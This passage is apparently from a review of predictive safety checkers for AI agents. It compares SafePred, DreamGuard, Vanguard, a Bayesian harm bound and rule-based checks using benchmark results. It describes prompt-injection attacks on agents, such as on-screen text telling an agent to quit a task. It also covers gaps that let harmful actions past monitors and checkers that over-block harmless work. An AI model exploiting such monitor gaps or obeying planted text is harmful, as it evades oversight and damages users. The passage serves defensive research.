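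By the same formula, a threshold of 0.3 implies that harm is less than half as bad as a false block, which can't be right for a car crash. Yet this was the only threshold in the driving tests that didn't cause false alarms. The formula is a simplification, because a checker can sometimes wait for more evidence and still intervene in time. The result also suggests that the chain overestimated the risk in safe runs, perhaps because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built it from scenarios chosen to produce violations. A developer would have to test a threshold on ordinary tasks before relying on it.

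### Prompting a language model to forecast

ProbGuard needs predicates and recordings for each kind of task. SafePred avoids this by prompting a general language model to forecast the consequences of each action. It is designed for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the possible states are too varied for a short list of predicates to describe.

The forecasting model receives the user's task, a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a set of safety policies. It then writes:

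- a short-term forecast of how the screen will change
- a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the task, including any damage that would be hard to undo
- a list of the policies that the action would violate, with reasons
- advice on what to do instead, if it finds a violation

A fixed formula converts the violated policies into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, SafePred rejects the action, and the agent uses the advice to revise its plan and propose another action. Chen and colleagues made the long-term forecast a single general description rather than a simulated series of future screens, because errors would accumulate from one screen to the next.

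In one example, a user asked the agent to indent some lines of code, but text planted on the screen told the agent to stop immediately. The agent proposed giving up. SafePred predicted that giving up would leave the screen unchanged but fail the task. It rejected the action and advised the agent to ignore the text and indent the lines.

SafePred classed giving up as a violation because one of its policies requires every action to serve the user's goal. This broad policy lets it flag harms that the more specific policies don't mention. But the risk score still depends on violated policies, so SafePred can predict damage correctly and still allow the action if no policy seems to cover it. SafePred also uses this policy to keep the agent on task, so some of its benefit may have little to do with safety.

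### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains attacks and risky office and programming tasks, and WASP contains attacks planted in web pages. The researchers compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges the current action without forecasting its consequences. Both checkers used Qwen3-Max.

| Checker | OS-Harm runs without a violation | OS-Harm safe success | WASP runs without a violation | WASP safe success |
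|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 14.0% | 89.3% | 58.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

These are large gains, but they provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent broke a policy in three of these tasks without a checker and in none with SafePred. A general safety warning in the prompt also eliminated the violations, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

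The paper reports a 35.0% success rate for SafePred on the 44 long-term tasks, which appears to be an error because no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that rate. Its other figures imply 35 successes across all 100 tasks, 24 of them on short-term tasks. That leaves 11 successes on the long-term tasks, or 25.0%, compared with 10 without a checker. So nearly all the improvement in task success came from the short-term tasks.

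Forecasting also made little difference to how accurately the checker judged individual actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classifies text according to written policies. SafePred's advice may therefore matter more than its forecasts. A separate diagnostic study of predictive guardrails tests whether forecasts themselves help.

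The results also varied with the forecasting model. Chen and colleagues tried six models on OS-Harm, and the share of runs without a violation ranged from 92% to 99%. Task success ranged from 19% to 38%, and with at least one model the agent completed fewer tasks than without a checker. Chen and colleagues attribute this to smaller models treating reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

To make a forecaster that needs less compute, Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 forecasts written by larger models. With it, 94% of runs had no violation, up from 87% without a checker, and 23% of tasks succeeded, up from 22%. The training examples and the test tasks both came from OS-Harm, so SafePred-8B might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

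With Qwen3-Max, SafePred raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and average time from 78.5 to 232.6 (apparently seconds per task). HarmonyGuard took about as long, so most of the delay comes from having a language model review every step. SafePred-8B was only slightly faster, at 212.5.

Other systems apply forecasting to particular interfaces. SafeMCP uses a language model's forecasts to regulate an agent's access to tools, and SeerGuard is designed for agents that operate phones.

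### A small model that tracks risk

A checker can forecast consequences without writing the forecast out. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to summarize the whole run so far as a fixed-size set of numbers. A separate language model, Qwen3-4B, converts the text of each step into numbers, which the network uses to update its summary. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

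Before each action, DreamGuard predicts what the summary will be after the action and computes two scores from this prediction. The first estimates the probability that the action will cause harm immediately, and the second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for the second score was 1 at a harmful step and the step just before it, and decreased for earlier steps, so the network learned to treat early warning signs as weak evidence.

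At run time, DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps in two ways, then combines the averages with the immediate score. The combined score rises if any one of them is high or if several are moderately high. With invented scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and equal weights of 1, it would be:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.664

DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate score is above one threshold, and holds it if the combined score is above another. Otherwise, the action runs.

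Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. They took the highest score from each run in a set of safe runs and ordered these scores from lowest to highest. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, for example, the threshold would be the 95th score. New safe runs would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time, provided they resembled the first set. This method doesn't limit how many harmful runs the checker misses.

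Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and used the same thresholds for three other benchmarks. They also tested SafePred.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged by DreamGuard | Safe runs flagged by DreamGuard | Harmful runs flagged by SafePred | Safe runs flagged by SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
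| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on the benchmark it was trained on, though it was tested on different runs. The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, so a 3.7% false-alarm rate would mean one flagged safe run. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard flagged 29.4% of safe runs, so a threshold set on one kind of task may not suit another. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the new setting.

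The comparison with SafePred is less reliable because Lin and colleagues were testing a competing system, and the tasks were unlike the computer-screen tasks SafePred was designed for. But DreamGuard was far faster, averaging 25 milliseconds per check while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds.

Forecasting reduced DreamGuard's false alarms on ASSE-Security. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of a predicted next state, the share of safe runs flagged rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the share of harmful runs flagged hardly changed. But DreamGuard produces only scores, so unlike SafePred, it can't give the agent a reason or suggest an alternative.

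### A model that writes a forecast and then a verdict

Like SafePred, JANUS trains a language model to forecast in words, but it rewards forecasts that lead to correct verdicts. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and called the resulting checker Vanguard. At each step, Vanguard writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next. It then uses the forecast and the run so far to label the situation "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", and only the last label blocks the action.

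For training, Xiong and colleagues used language models to simulate agents, tools and attacks, so no real system was at risk. They cut the simulated runs off at important decisions, which gave 75,180 examples, and GPT-5.5 labelled each one and summarised what happened next. During training, the model wrote eight forecasts for each example and eight verdicts for each forecast. The reward for a forecast was:

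reward = 0.5 × similarity to what happened + 0.5 × average score of its verdicts

The verdict score depends mainly on whether the label is correct. A forecast with a similarity of 0.6 and verdicts averaging 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.7. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only similarity or only the verdicts, the checker let more harm through and the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks.

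Vanguard was tested with a Qwen3-32B agent. The table shows the share of runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe.

| Benchmark | No checker | Qwen3-8B before training | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

The agent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks both with Vanguard and without a checker, compared with 58.8% with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Xiong and colleagues didn't report task completion for the other benchmarks, so the largest improvement, on LPS-Bench, might have come with many false blocks. They also based some of their training categories on the papers that introduced LPS-Bench and Agent-SafetyBench, which may have given Vanguard an advantage on those tests.

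JANUS provides better evidence than SafePred that forecasting itself helps. A version trained without forecasting let harm through in an average of 14.9% of runs on three benchmarks, compared with 7.2% for Vanguard. With that version, the agent also completed only 52.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. When the checker received a summary of what actually happened next, the harm rate fell to 5.2%, so a perfect forecast would have improved the result only a little. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain part of these differences.

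Vanguard was much less effective when it had to decide early. With access to only the first quarter of each run, it let harm through in an average of 28.0% of runs. This fell to 17.5% with half the run and 7.2% with all of it. During training, it saw at most 6,000 characters of history, or about two pages. If the same limit applied in deployment, it could miss the graphics-driver problem when the agent had set up the tool much earlier. The paper doesn't report the time or cost per action, but Vanguard has to write two pieces of text for every check.

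### A bound on the probability of harm

The checkers above each rely on one simulator, so a confident error can let a harmful action through. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their checker assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It then estimates how likely the action is to cause harm under each theory that remains plausible, and bases its decision on the highest estimate.

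The mathematical argument assumes that one of the theories is true and that it started with a probability *P* above zero. For a small number δ chosen in advance, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ × *P* is at most δ. Evidence can therefore make the true theory look unlikely for a while, but it rarely reduces the theory's probability to a tiny fraction of *P*.

Suppose the checker starts with ten equally likely theories, so P is 0.1, and sets δ to 0.1. There is then at least a 90% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 1%. The checker can discard theories well below 1% and be fairly confident that it hasn't discarded the true one. As long as it hasn't, the following holds:

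true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any remaining theory

For example, suppose an agent wants to delete some old log files. The evidence has practically ruled out seven of the ten theories, which leaves three:

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the logs | 90% | 0.1% |
| Staff occasionally consult the logs | 8% | 5% |
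| Auditors will need the logs | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 1.7%. With a 5% threshold, a checker using this average would allow the deletion. The bound is 60%, so a checker using the bound would reject it.

The paper also proves a version of the bound that doesn't discard any theories. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest result and divides it by δ × P. Here that gives (0.02 × 0.6) / 0.01 = 1.2, which provides no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

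The example also shows why this approach may be too cautious. The checker blocks the deletion because of a single theory with a probability of 2%, and if that theory is false, it has blocked a harmless action. More evidence usually makes false theories less likely. But if the checker keeps blocking the deletion, it never observes what deletion does, and it may never get the evidence that would refute the pessimistic theory unless somebody asks the auditors.

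More theories make the problem worse. If the checker started with a million equally likely theories instead of ten, P would be one in a million, and the checker would have to keep theories with extremely low probabilities. Some of them would probably predict harm from almost any action. Starting with fewer theories makes the checker less cautious but increases the risk that none of them is true, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

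In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop safer AI systems based on related ideas. None of ProbGuard, SafePred, DreamGuard and Vanguard calculates a bound of this kind. A developer could imitate it by running several different simulators and acting on the most pessimistic forecast. This would catch some harms that a single simulator misses, but it would use more computation and block more harmless actions. It also wouldn't provide the same guarantee, because all the simulators could be wrong about the same action.

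## Whether predictions make agents safer

SafePred and Vanguard both reduced harm in their developers' tests. But a checker of this kind also gives the agent a second opinion, applies written rules and blocks actions, and any of these could reduce harm even if the forecasts were poor. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to find out what the forecasts contribute. Their team, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, compared three conditions:

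- **No forecast.** The agent acts without a simulator.
- **Advice.** The agent may ask a simulator about an action it is considering, but makes its own decision.
- **Gate.** The simulator assesses the agent's proposed actions, and software blocks those it rates as too risky. The agent receives the forecast and proposes another action, which the simulator assesses in turn.

The simulator was a language model prompted in the style of SafePred, and in the main tests it was the same model as the agent. The four agents were GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, which are recent models but not the strongest of late 2026.

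### HarnessAudit and IS-Bench

The office tasks came from HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software. Each task divides the work among several roles with different permissions, so an agent can go wrong by using another role's tool or passing private details to a role that shouldn't have them.

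HarnessAudit scores an agent's use of ordinary tools, access to records and sharing of information separately, then averages the three to get a safety score. Each score starts at 100 and falls with each violation. An agent loses 15 points for calling a tool that its role doesn't need and 30 for calling a forbidden one. If it calls one of each and commits no other violations, its safety score is (55 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 85.

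An agent that does nothing scores 100 for safety on HarnessAudit. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of actions, and that agents that completed more work tended to score lower on safety. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74 for task completion and 34 for safety, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56 for completion and 77 for safety. HarnessAudit's overall score therefore multiplies safety by a second score that depends mostly on task completion. Zhao and colleagues reported safety and completion separately.

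The household tasks came from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 simulated tasks containing 388 hazards. It checks each safety condition at the point in the task where it applies. For example, the agent must clean a stained plate before putting an apple on it and turn off the stove after cooking. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It completed 67.5% safely when the prompt listed the safety conditions. Many of its failures therefore came from not noticing a hazard rather than from being unable to avoid it.

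### Results with advice and with a gate

On HarnessAudit, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents. Zhao and colleagues reported these scores out of 100:

| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecast | Completion, advice | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
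| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

On IS-Bench, the gate raised the confirmed safe success rate for one agent and lowered it for three. This rate counts a run only if the agent completed the task and the benchmark could confirm that it did so safely.

| Agent | Safe success, no forecast | Safe success, advice | Safe success, gate | Task success, no forecast | Task success, gate |
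|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice on IS-Bench, yet its safe success rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so the smaller changes for Qwen and Terra under the gate could easily be chance too. Qwen's drop was one task out of 161. Terra's rate rose slightly under the gate, instead of falling, when runs with undetermined safety are excluded.

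Even Gemini's large gain is doubtful. Its percentages match 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without the gate and 31 in 94 with it. If those were the counts, the gate didn't produce more safe successes, and the rate may have risen because fewer runs were scored. The household results therefore don't show whether gates help or fail in that setting.

The office results are firmer. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without forecasts three times, and its safety scores ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. The gains for Qwen, GLM and Terra are much larger than this 2-point spread, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger. The gate also improved Qwen's safety score when a different model made the forecasts, though the gains were smaller, at 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

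Advice helped little. On the office tasks, the agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. But the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was between 0% and 20%. On the household tasks, they asked for advice in at most 16% of runs. With advice, Qwen's safety score on the office tasks fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points, whichever of the three models made the forecasts.

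The agents' recorded reasoning suggests one cause. In several runs, an agent prepared an action, received a forecast of zero risk and treated it as permission to go ahead. One agent requested a forecast for a compliance report it was about to file. The forecast predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

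The gate also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task (6.31 times as many) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.15 times as many). Each check sends the history and policies to the simulator again, and each rejection requires a new proposal and another check.

### Accurate forecasts that miss the harm

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs, where they could compare each forecast with what the agent did next. Several models had high accuracy but low recall, meaning that most of their verdicts were right but they missed many of the harmful actions.

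This can happen whenever harmful actions are rare. Suppose a run has 100 steps, of which 10 are harmful, and the forecaster flags two of the harmful steps and one harmless step:

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless steps | 1 | 89 |

Consider a forecaster that checks 100 steps, 10 of them harmful, and correctly labels 2 of the harmful steps and 89 of the safe ones. Its accuracy is (2 + 89) / 100 = 91%, but its recall, the share of harmful steps it catches, is only 2/10 = 20%. A program that called every step safe would be 90% accurate and catch none of the harmful ones. A developer who chose a forecaster by accuracy alone might therefore choose one that misses most harmful steps.

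A checker needs to predict what a particular action will change, which is a different skill from predicting what usually happens next. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents, found that models good at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably good at predicting the effects of interventions. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but nearly all of them misjudged its size so badly that assuming no effect would have been more accurate. Errors in size matter for a checker that blocks actions when the expected damage exceeds a set level.

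### Forecasts several steps ahead

The main reason to use forecasts is that some actions cause harm only later. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs a database migration, which causes damage one or two steps later.

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench, counting the proposed action as the first. In their example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing personal identifiers, and then acknowledges that the job is done. A forecaster that sees only the proposed inspection should predict harm only at the third action.

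For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall on the office tasks when it judged the later risk directly. Simulating the steps in between didn't reliably help. With the full policies, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate six actions ahead when it simulated each step than when it judged that action directly, but it caught fewer of the risks.

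This test is harder than a checker's actual job. To be right about the third action, the forecaster has to predict both what the agent will do and what will follow. It also has to get the timing exactly right. If it predicts that the agent will publish the identifiers at the fourth action instead of the third, the error counts as both a miss and a false alarm, though the warning would still be useful. DreamGuard's training penalizes timing errors less, because its target score rises gradually as harm approaches. Still, the drop in recall is a serious problem for prompted forecasters, because it affects the delayed harms that prediction is supposed to catch.

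### Altered forecasts

To test whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate in place and changed what it received. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbled its key words. In a fifth, they inverted the forecast, so that a risky action appeared safe and a safe one risky. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, which is a separate copy of the environment. These are the HarnessAudit scores for safety and completion:

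| What the gate received | Qwen, safety | Qwen, completion | Gemini, safety | Gemini, completion | GLM, safety | GLM, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 85.7 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 89.7 | 73.8 | 78.6 |

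For each agent, the inverted forecast produced the highest safety score in the table. Most actions are harmless, so an inverted gate presumably blocks most of what the agent proposes, leaving few violations for HarnessAudit to count. A gate can therefore raise the safety score by obstructing work, and the score means little without the completion score.

Obstruction doesn't explain all of the safety gain from the normal gate. Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points with normal forecasts, while its completion score fell by only 1.2. GLM's completion score fell by 8.4 points, so obstruction may account for more of its safety gain.

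The other alterations show less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. The paper treats the results as evidence that agents don't make faithful use of a forecast's content, but all four versions changed only the explanation. They kept the simulator's original judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still act on it. When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled, so Gemini probably did use it.

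None of these alterations tests a better forecaster. They show what happens when the information gets worse, and only the sandbox provides better information.

### Running the action in a sandbox

The sandbox recreates the current situation in a separate copy, runs the proposed action there and applies the available safety checks. The result is close to a perfect forecast of the action's immediate effects. With this better information, Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, about ten points above the normal gate, and its completion rose slightly. Qwen and GLM hardly benefited, with about the same safety scores as when they used their own forecasts.

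Violations still occurred in all three cases. A sandbox test covers one action from one starting point, and it finds only the harms its safety checks cover. An agent can pass the test with a harmless first step and then cause harm through later decisions. The developer must also be able to copy the environment, which is possible for a database but not for a customer's reaction to an email.

A correct warning may not prevent an unsafe action. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The agent then proposed pouring again, and this time the simulator put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output still described the strip as live. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed the safety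 check.

### Simulators offered as tools

An agent that has to decide for itself when to use a simulator may fail to benefit from it, even if the simulator is perfect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models optional access to a simulator in two puzzle games, a navigation task and a robot-arm task. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so poor predictions couldn't explain a bad result.

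Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for the other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly all tasks, yet its average success fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rose from 77% to 89% in one game, where the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling in.

When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before acting, average success fell in all four tasks. Agents often kept replanning or repeated the same moves instead of making progress. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, though this may be partly because they called it more when they were already stuck.

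These experiments measured task success rather than safety, and the newest model in them was GPT-5. But they help explain why advice had so little effect in the Harbin study. An agent has to choose which action to test, interpret the forecast and change its plan, and it can fail at any of these steps. With a gate, the agent no longer decides when to check or whether the action is allowed, but it still has to find an alternative if the action is blocked.

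### Where prediction has helped

Prediction worked better when it was used for a single irreversible decision. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on WebShop, a simulated online store where checking out ends the task. Before each purchase, a text simulator predicted whether buying the item would complete the task successfully. If the prediction was yes, the agent bought the item; otherwise, it kept shopping.

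| Agent | Success without checks | Success with up to 4 checks | Success with up to 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents in the experiment did better with checks, although the strongest gained only a few points. Agents often gained less when allowed more checks. Li and colleagues think this is because repeated checks change the conversation and lead the agent into situations the simulator handles less well. A wrong purchase is a mild harm, but the same method could apply to a payment or a deletion.

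Li and colleagues also trained their simulators on recorded runs. After this training, a small Qwen2.5-7B model predicted the next state exactly in 99.9% of cases in a household text game and 79.1% in WebShop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples, did so in 77.0% and 56.7%. Long simulations were less reliable in WebShop than in the games, mainly because the simulator had to invent search results. Starting the simulation from real search results almost eliminated this problem for the GPT-4o agent. A checker will therefore probably do better if it works from current facts and looks only a short way ahead.

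The Harbin study tested only prompted forecasters as gates, so its results may not apply to trained ones such as Vanguard. Its office results are more favourable than its title suggests. Multiplying each agent's average safety score by its average completion score gives a rough combined measure, similar to the one HarnessAudit uses. On this measure, the gate improved all four agents, with Qwen rising from 64 to 70 and GLM from 55 to 58. With inverted forecasts, Qwen would score only 12.

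The study can't show how much of this gain came from prediction, because it had no gate in which a model judged the current action without forecasting anything. Zhao and colleagues also gave the simulator safety policies that don't appear in their description of the agent's input, so the gate may have helped partly by applying rules the agent hadn't seen.

Two earlier comparisons come closer to answering the question, but their results differ. SafePred labelled individual actions only about one percentage point more accurately than a checker that didn't forecast. But when Xiong and colleagues trained a version of Vanguard without forecasting, it let through about twice as much harm as the version with forecasting. Forecasting may therefore add little when a developer only prompts a general model to forecast, and more when training rewards forecasts that lead to correct verdicts.

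## Where rules and models come from, and what they miss

A checker with explicit rules or a planning model can detect only the harms that somebody has written into it, and even a simulator such as SafePred compares its forecasts with written policies. These policies often start as sentences that a company wrote for its human staff. A developer then has to turn each sentence into something a program can run, and can lose part of the meaning at every step.

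### From a policy sentence to a running check

Suppose an online shop wants to avoid paying money it doesn't owe. Its staff handbook says, "If an item arrives damaged, you may give the customer a reasonable refund." A developer wants to turn this sentence into a check on the agent's refund tool.

The sentence covers only part of the shop's aim. The agent can also send free replacements, and whoever wrote the handbook never considered a customer who gets both a refund and a replacement. A check based on the sentence will therefore ignore the replacement. The developer can't find a hazard like this by reading the policy more carefully, because the policy doesn't mention it.

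Deciding what is "reasonable" takes judgement, so the developer replaces the word with a $50 limit. The check now allows a $50 refund for a scratch on a $55 lamp, which most employees would refuse, and blocks a $60 refund for a $400 coffee machine that arrived in pieces, which most would approve.

The check also has to establish that the item arrived damaged. The shop's database records when the courier delivered the parcel but not the condition of the contents. The developer therefore uses the closest fact the checker can observe, whether the customer reported damage, and a customer can meet that condition by lying.

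The finished check examines one call at a time, so it misses harm that comes from many permitted calls together. If the agent refunds $50 for the same coffee machine ten times, every call is within the limit, but the shop has paid out $500 for a $400 machine.

Testing the code against its own conditions wouldn't reveal any of these four gaps, and each needs a different repair. A running total for each order would stop the repeated refunds. A photo would give some evidence of damage, and an employee could decide on refunds above the limit. To guard against hazards nobody thought of, the shop could allow only the tool calls that a rule permits, as AWS's gateway does, though this would also block many harmless actions.

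### Rules written by experts

Few studies measure how much work it takes to write rules by hand. Wang and colleagues report how many AgentSpec rules they needed, but not how many hours they spent writing them. On average, a code rule covered 30 risky requests and a household rule covered about 21 hazards, though the code figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design. In driving, they needed 6 rules for 8 scenarios because each law describes a different situation.

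Planning models also take expert work, but a developer can reuse them. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes automated testing of video games, where one expert-written model of a game's mechanics can be used for hundreds of tests. The expert has to revise the model only when the game changes substantially.

Even when the policy is explicit, hand-written code can miss many violations. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar et al., 2025) cites results for hard-coded rules on two access-control tests. In one, a hospital agent must refuse questions that would reveal data the user's role isn't allowed to see. The rules caught 90.7% of the forbidden requests, with a precision of 76.6%. In the other, a web agent must refuse activities that certain users aren't allowed to do. The rules caught only 58.0% of those requests, with a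 precision of 95.1%. The code probably failed to recognise some forbidden requests from the text it received. Unforeseen hazards can't explain the misses, because both benchmarks define in advance what is forbidden.

### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, write AgentSpec rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, and three example rules. For the code and household agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest. They summarised the household hazards as ten guidelines for o1 to implement. For driving, o1 based its rules on the traffic laws alone.

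| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Household | 10 | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Driving | 6 | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

Many of the failures came from rules that were too narrow. One code rule, meant to protect critical configuration files, covered only the files and folders named in the examples. A household rule against heating unsuitable objects didn't flag a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Another, meant to stop the agent misplacing a lit candle, never checked whether the agent was picking one up. In driving, o1 applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

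Other rules were too broad. o1 turned the vague guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule for preventing collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

### What incomplete coverage means in practice

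At a recall of 70.96%, a checker blocks 71 of every 100 hazardous actions and lets 29 through. If its precision is 95.56%, those 71 correct rejections come with about three false blocks:

71 / 0.9556 ≈ 74 rejections

A developer who audits the log would find 74 rejections, nearly all of them correct, and no sign of the 29 actions that the check wrongly allowed. Raising precision to 100% would remove the three false blocks, but those 29 actions would still pass.

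These misses are also systematic. A rule that doesn't recognise wine in a kettle will fail every time the agent heats wine in one. If two checkers' misses were unrelated, adding a second checker with the same recall would leave about 8 of the 100 hazards undetected (0.29 × 0.29 = 0.084). But two developers working from the same policy will probably leave out some of the same things.

The figure of 29 depends on the paper's labels for precision and recall, which may be swapped. *AgentSpec* calls 95.56% the precision in its abstract, but its results section describes the same figure as the share of risky household cases that the rules stopped, which is the usual definition of recall. The test contained 225 risky cases, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%. If the rules also blocked 88 safe cases, their precision would be 215 / 303, or 70.96%, the figure the paper reports as recall. If the labels are swapped,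 o1's rules missed about 4 hazards in 100, but about 29 in 100 of the cases they blocked were safe, which would be consistent with the ban on pouring.

### Translating a task into PDDL

A planning model needs rules, an initial state and a goal, and a language model can get any of these wrong without producing an obvious error. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested this with simple planning problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The language model had to write the PDDL problem file from a description of the problem and a correct domain file.

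The same problem can be written correctly in PDDL in many ways, so comparing the text of two files isn't enough to tell whether they describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues turned each file into a graph of objects and facts and added any facts that the goal implied but didn't state. They counted the model's file as correct if its graph matched the reference graph, regardless of the objects' names.

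Of the planning problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid in form and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the description. A developer who accepted every solvable problem would have accepted about 70 wrong ones for every 100 generated. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, matched the description 34.2% of the time.

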